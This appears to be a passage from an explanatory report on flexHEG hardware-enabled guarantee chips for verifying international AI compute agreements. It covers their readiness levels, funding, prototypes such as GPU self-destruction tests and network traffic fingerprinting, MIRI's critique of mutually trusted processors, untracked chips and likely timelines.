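Engineers often rate a technology's maturity using *technology readiness levels*, which run from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in use. At level 4, a component works in the laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 7 it works in the setting it was designed for.

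In August 2024 the components listed in the memo ranged from level 2, little more than an idea, to level 6. The goal was level 7 or above for all of them, with "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited teams to attempt this within a year and offered to pay extra for speed. It also offered money for stress-testing the designs or challenging the assumptions behind them.

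| Source of the target | Readiness sought | Time allowed | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo (August 2024) | 7 or above, for each component | About 16 months | Not stated |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2024) | Usually 6 to 7, for components | 12 months | $1 million to $4 million |
| IFP (after the 2025 report) | 5 to 6, for a mature prototype | 3 years | About $30 million |

The IFP essay proposes more funding and three times as much time as the 2024 call, to reach a lower level. The figures are not strictly comparable, since making a whole system work is harder than making a single part work. Even so, two people who helped design flexHEGs now expect the work to take much longer than the memo suggested. Their programme would also end before production and leave the rest to industry.

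The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $4.1 million in grants in the 2024 round. The investor Jaan Tallinn was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million, and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. Tegmark, who is president of the institute, is therefore linked to flexHEG through the institute's funding.

About three-quarters of the money was for companies. Earendil was due $1.34 million for two projects, one on layers of security and one on standards. Amodo Design had the largest single grant, $1.23 million, and TamperSec, which makes enclosures, was due $461,000. Most of the rest was for university groups, including $512,000 for the University of Southern California. Longterm Wiki lists a separate $500,000 grant from Tallinn in 2024 to the company Saturn Data for work on flexHEG prototypes.

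ARIA, which commissioned the 2025 report, has mostly funded other work. Its *Funded projects* includes mathematical work on languages for writing specifications and models. It had also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop machine learning for AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees, but *Safeguarded AI* records that it cancelled this part of the programme in a "strategic pivot". Although the cancelled part did not concern chips, it was the larger project that might have included a proof-checking chip.

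### What people have built

The clearest published test result concerns self-destruction. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, a developer supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported eight attempts to destroy a GPU. Several shattered or pulverised the chip, while in others it survived or the outcome was unclear. The tests show that a tamper response can physically destroy a chip, but they did not include a sensor to trigger it. The device would also need safety certification before anyone could ship it or install it in an ordinary data centre.

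Other prototypes are harder to judge. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures a chip's power consumption from outside. A team listed in the PL Network directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof, policy-enforcing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. The entry gives no test results, so an outsider cannot tell whether the prototypes would stop an attacker or only illustrate the idea.

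Some work has moved off the chip. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a device that sits beside a network cable and takes digital fingerprints of all the traffic that passes. Its designers have to decide whether the fingerprints should cover addressing information. Equipment along the route may rewrite that information, so including it can give the same file different fingerprints at different points. If they leave it out, someone could hide a message in it.

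Location checks may be the easiest part to build, because they depend on the speed of light. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites proposals for a full prototype. Servers in known places would send signals to a chip and time the replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it look closer only by putting a copy of its secret key on a machine near the server.

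Software that uses existing security features predates the flexHEG proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-backed compute governance* describes a 2023 proof of concept with the company Mithril Security.

There is no known evidence that anyone met the memo's target of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Parts exist at different stages of development, but no one has publicly demonstrated an AI chip with a guarantee processor, a secure enclosure and a working rule inside. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne's roadmap still listed the enclosure, the processor, an accurate compute graph and automatic checking as separate projects to be integrated later, which suggests that such a chip was still far off.

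No known device, even an experimental one, checks a formal proof before letting an AI chip run a program. The gates that exist or are under development check signatures, software versions, locations or signs of tampering. This gap is surprising because a proof checker can be very small. A laboratory could probably build a demonstration for a simple processor and a simple memory rule with 2026 tools. For a GPU, it would first need a formal description of the machine code.

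### How outsiders received the idea

The most direct challenge comes from MIRI, a research institute that works on verifying AI agreements. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers "strongly de-prioritize" making processors that two rival states can both trust. An international flexHEG agreement would require a guarantee processor of this kind.

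Cankaya argues that new AI hardware takes years to reach customers, while a verification system for a sudden agreement should be ready in weeks or months. Cankaya also cites research showing that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Another reason is that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, make hardware that fully resists tampering by a highly capable state.

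The nuclear precedent is the strongest of these points, because the nuclear researchers had far more time and a simpler task. An inspector's radiation detector compares a measurement with a template, whereas a guarantee processor has to follow the work of an AI chip.

Cankaya would have each side trust only its own equipment. The system works roughly as follows:

- Devices on the data centre's network cables send the inspectors fingerprints of all the traffic but not the traffic itself. The owner keeps the full record.
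- The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
- The owner, the inspectors and a third party each supply one of these computers. All of them check that the data matches the fingerprints, then repeat the computation and check it against the rules.
- A short verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

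Most of the parts that both sides must trust are pieces of glass, such as optical splitters. An optical splitter copies a light signal into two fibres. It contains no logic, so an inspector with a microscope can confirm that it does nothing else.

Cankaya also criticises flexHEG designers' most common example of a claim to verify. A verifier who knew only the total FLOP behind a model, or the share of a data centre used for training, could tell little about whether a state was following rules on which models it may deploy and for what purposes. Petrie and colleagues would probably agree, since they also propose to verify tests, safeguards and training methods. But they and Aarne have worked out a detailed procedure only for the FLOP count.

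*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a demonstration device for the fingerprinting design would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Standard network messages contain numbers that the sender may choose freely, so an owner could use them to smuggle out data. The device overwrites these with random numbers that both sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the result depends on both. Nobody has yet built such a filter in fixed circuits, which Cankaya thinks a treaty might require. It is also unclear how much of a data centre's ordinary traffic the inspectors could account for.

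These two critical documents share a lead author, so they count as one line of argument. Cankaya and colleagues also recommend the flexHEG reports as a thorough overview of the options, even though they chose a different option. To support their choice, they cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

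Some other assessments come from people close to the project. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), Petrie and academic specialists in hardware security say they think chips that need a licence to operate could give policymakers a stronger way to enforce safety rules. They also say that robust protection against tampering, possibly by states, will be essential and needs more research. An influential 2024 report on governable chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is no more independent, because Aarne co-wrote it.

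Nvidia would have to help with any design built into its chips, and it has publicly opposed some of what flexHEGs could do. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not contain kill switches or backdoors, because these would give attackers a way in. Reber was responding to American proposals for remote controls on exported GPUs and did not discuss flexHEGs. His objection applies quite well to a device that stops working when several governments fail to renew its firmware, but hardly to one that only verifies claims and reports nothing without its owner's consent. The flexHEG designers would answer that their device is open to inspection and that nobody could trigger its self-destruction remotely, but it would still contain a kill switch.

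The two camps have moved closer together on physical security for the data centre. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes extending today's piecemeal security features to cover an entire data centre, with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could watch and access controls that they could verify. Cankaya likewise relies on guarded buildings, cameras and inspections. The camps still disagree about whether both sides can ever trust a chip inside the building.

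### Chips outside the system

In an exchange under Dickson's critique, Omohundro said that his intended end state requires all AIs to run on one proven infrastructure. Petrie and colleagues, by contrast, expect flexHEGs to govern only the most computationally demanding AI development, because determined people can always find some computing power that lacks the device.

How much this matters depends on the rule's compute cap. An ordinary chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the speed used in the earlier training-run example, performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. To break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, someone would need roughly 8,000 such chips, which would be hard to buy, power and cool without attracting attention. To break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need about 80, which fit in a couple of racks. A secret facility therefore becomes easier to hide each time regulators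 lower the cap to keep up with better training methods.

Chips made before the agreement are the largest source of computing power not covered by it. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how quickly old chips drop out of frontier development assumes that the world's total computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. They note that slower growth would keep those chips useful for longer. A treaty that successfully caps the size of training runs might well have the same effect. Old chips become obsolete because leading models need ever more computation, so if the cap stays fixed, chips that could reach it when the treaty began can still reach it ten years later.

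Adding the device to existing hardware would reduce the problem if owners declare what they have. Petrie and Aarne consider such retrofitting especially important for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. For undeclared hardware, Petrie and colleagues rely on monitored chip factories, an international register, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. In their hopeful sketch of the future, rogue groups occasionally stockpile ordinary chips or gaming GPUs and agencies find them in time, but the sketch is not evidence that this would happen. A register of new chips would not cover old ones that went missing before it started.

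Monitoring the network doesn't close this gap either. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared hardware. Their device is meant only to keep the results of a secret computation from leaving the monitored data centre, and it does not stop the computation itself.

States that make chips can also leave an agreement by resuming production of ordinary ones. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even an enforced ruleset therefore could not bind everyone permanently. This exit would be gradual, which would give other states some warning. But only a few countries can make advanced AI chips, so the agreement would bind importing countries much more tightly than producing ones. A government that has to buy all its chips abroad may see this as a reason not to sign.

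One advantage of FlexHEGs over most other ways of regulating AI through computing power is that they could extend control from training to everyday use. Because weights would leave a device only in encrypted form, a thief with ordinary chips could not read or run them. This would not help with a model trained on other hardware or already published, so the benefit depends on covering the leading developers before they produce the most important models.

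### Whether it would come too late

Petrie and Aarne's target date of 2027 now looks unachievable for anything built into the chip. If a three-year programme like the one proposed in the IFP essay began in January 2027, and manufacturers waited for its results, they would be waiting until the end of 2029. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old, so ordinary chips would drop out of frontier development between late 2033 and late 2037. Manufacturers could save years by starting earlier, but they would need a reason to do so before seeing a finished design.

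AI can speed up only part of this work. Petrie and colleagues hoped that AI programming assistants would make verification software cheaper to write and update, and the 2026 proofs suggest they were right. Chip production and physical security tests are harder to speed up, because factories have their own schedules and a seal meant to last five years needs a long trial.

Petrie and colleagues discuss the objection openly. Some readers, they write, will find the proposal excessive for the problems AI poses today, and others will think the danger so urgent that it cannot arrive in time. They concede that one of these groups may be right. Their case for going ahead is that the research would pay off in several ways even if the full system came late:

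- Better hardware security would protect model weights from thieves.
- Less secure versions could help regulators within one country, where the parties trust each other more.
- A handful of trusted devices would be enough for two states to test a model together without revealing it.
- Verification would remain useful after very powerful AI had arrived.

The joint tests are the most persuasive item because they need a few machines instead of a worldwide replacement of hardware. The last item is a much weaker answer to the objection, because a device that arrives after powerful AI has been developed is too late if the purpose is to prevent a disaster during that development.

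They also recommend keeping inspections, whistleblower rewards and financial intelligence ready, since governments could introduce many of these sooner. If the main states trusted each other enough, these simpler methods might make flexHEGs unnecessary. Cankaya's system is instead designed for states that do not trust each other at all and have only months to prepare.
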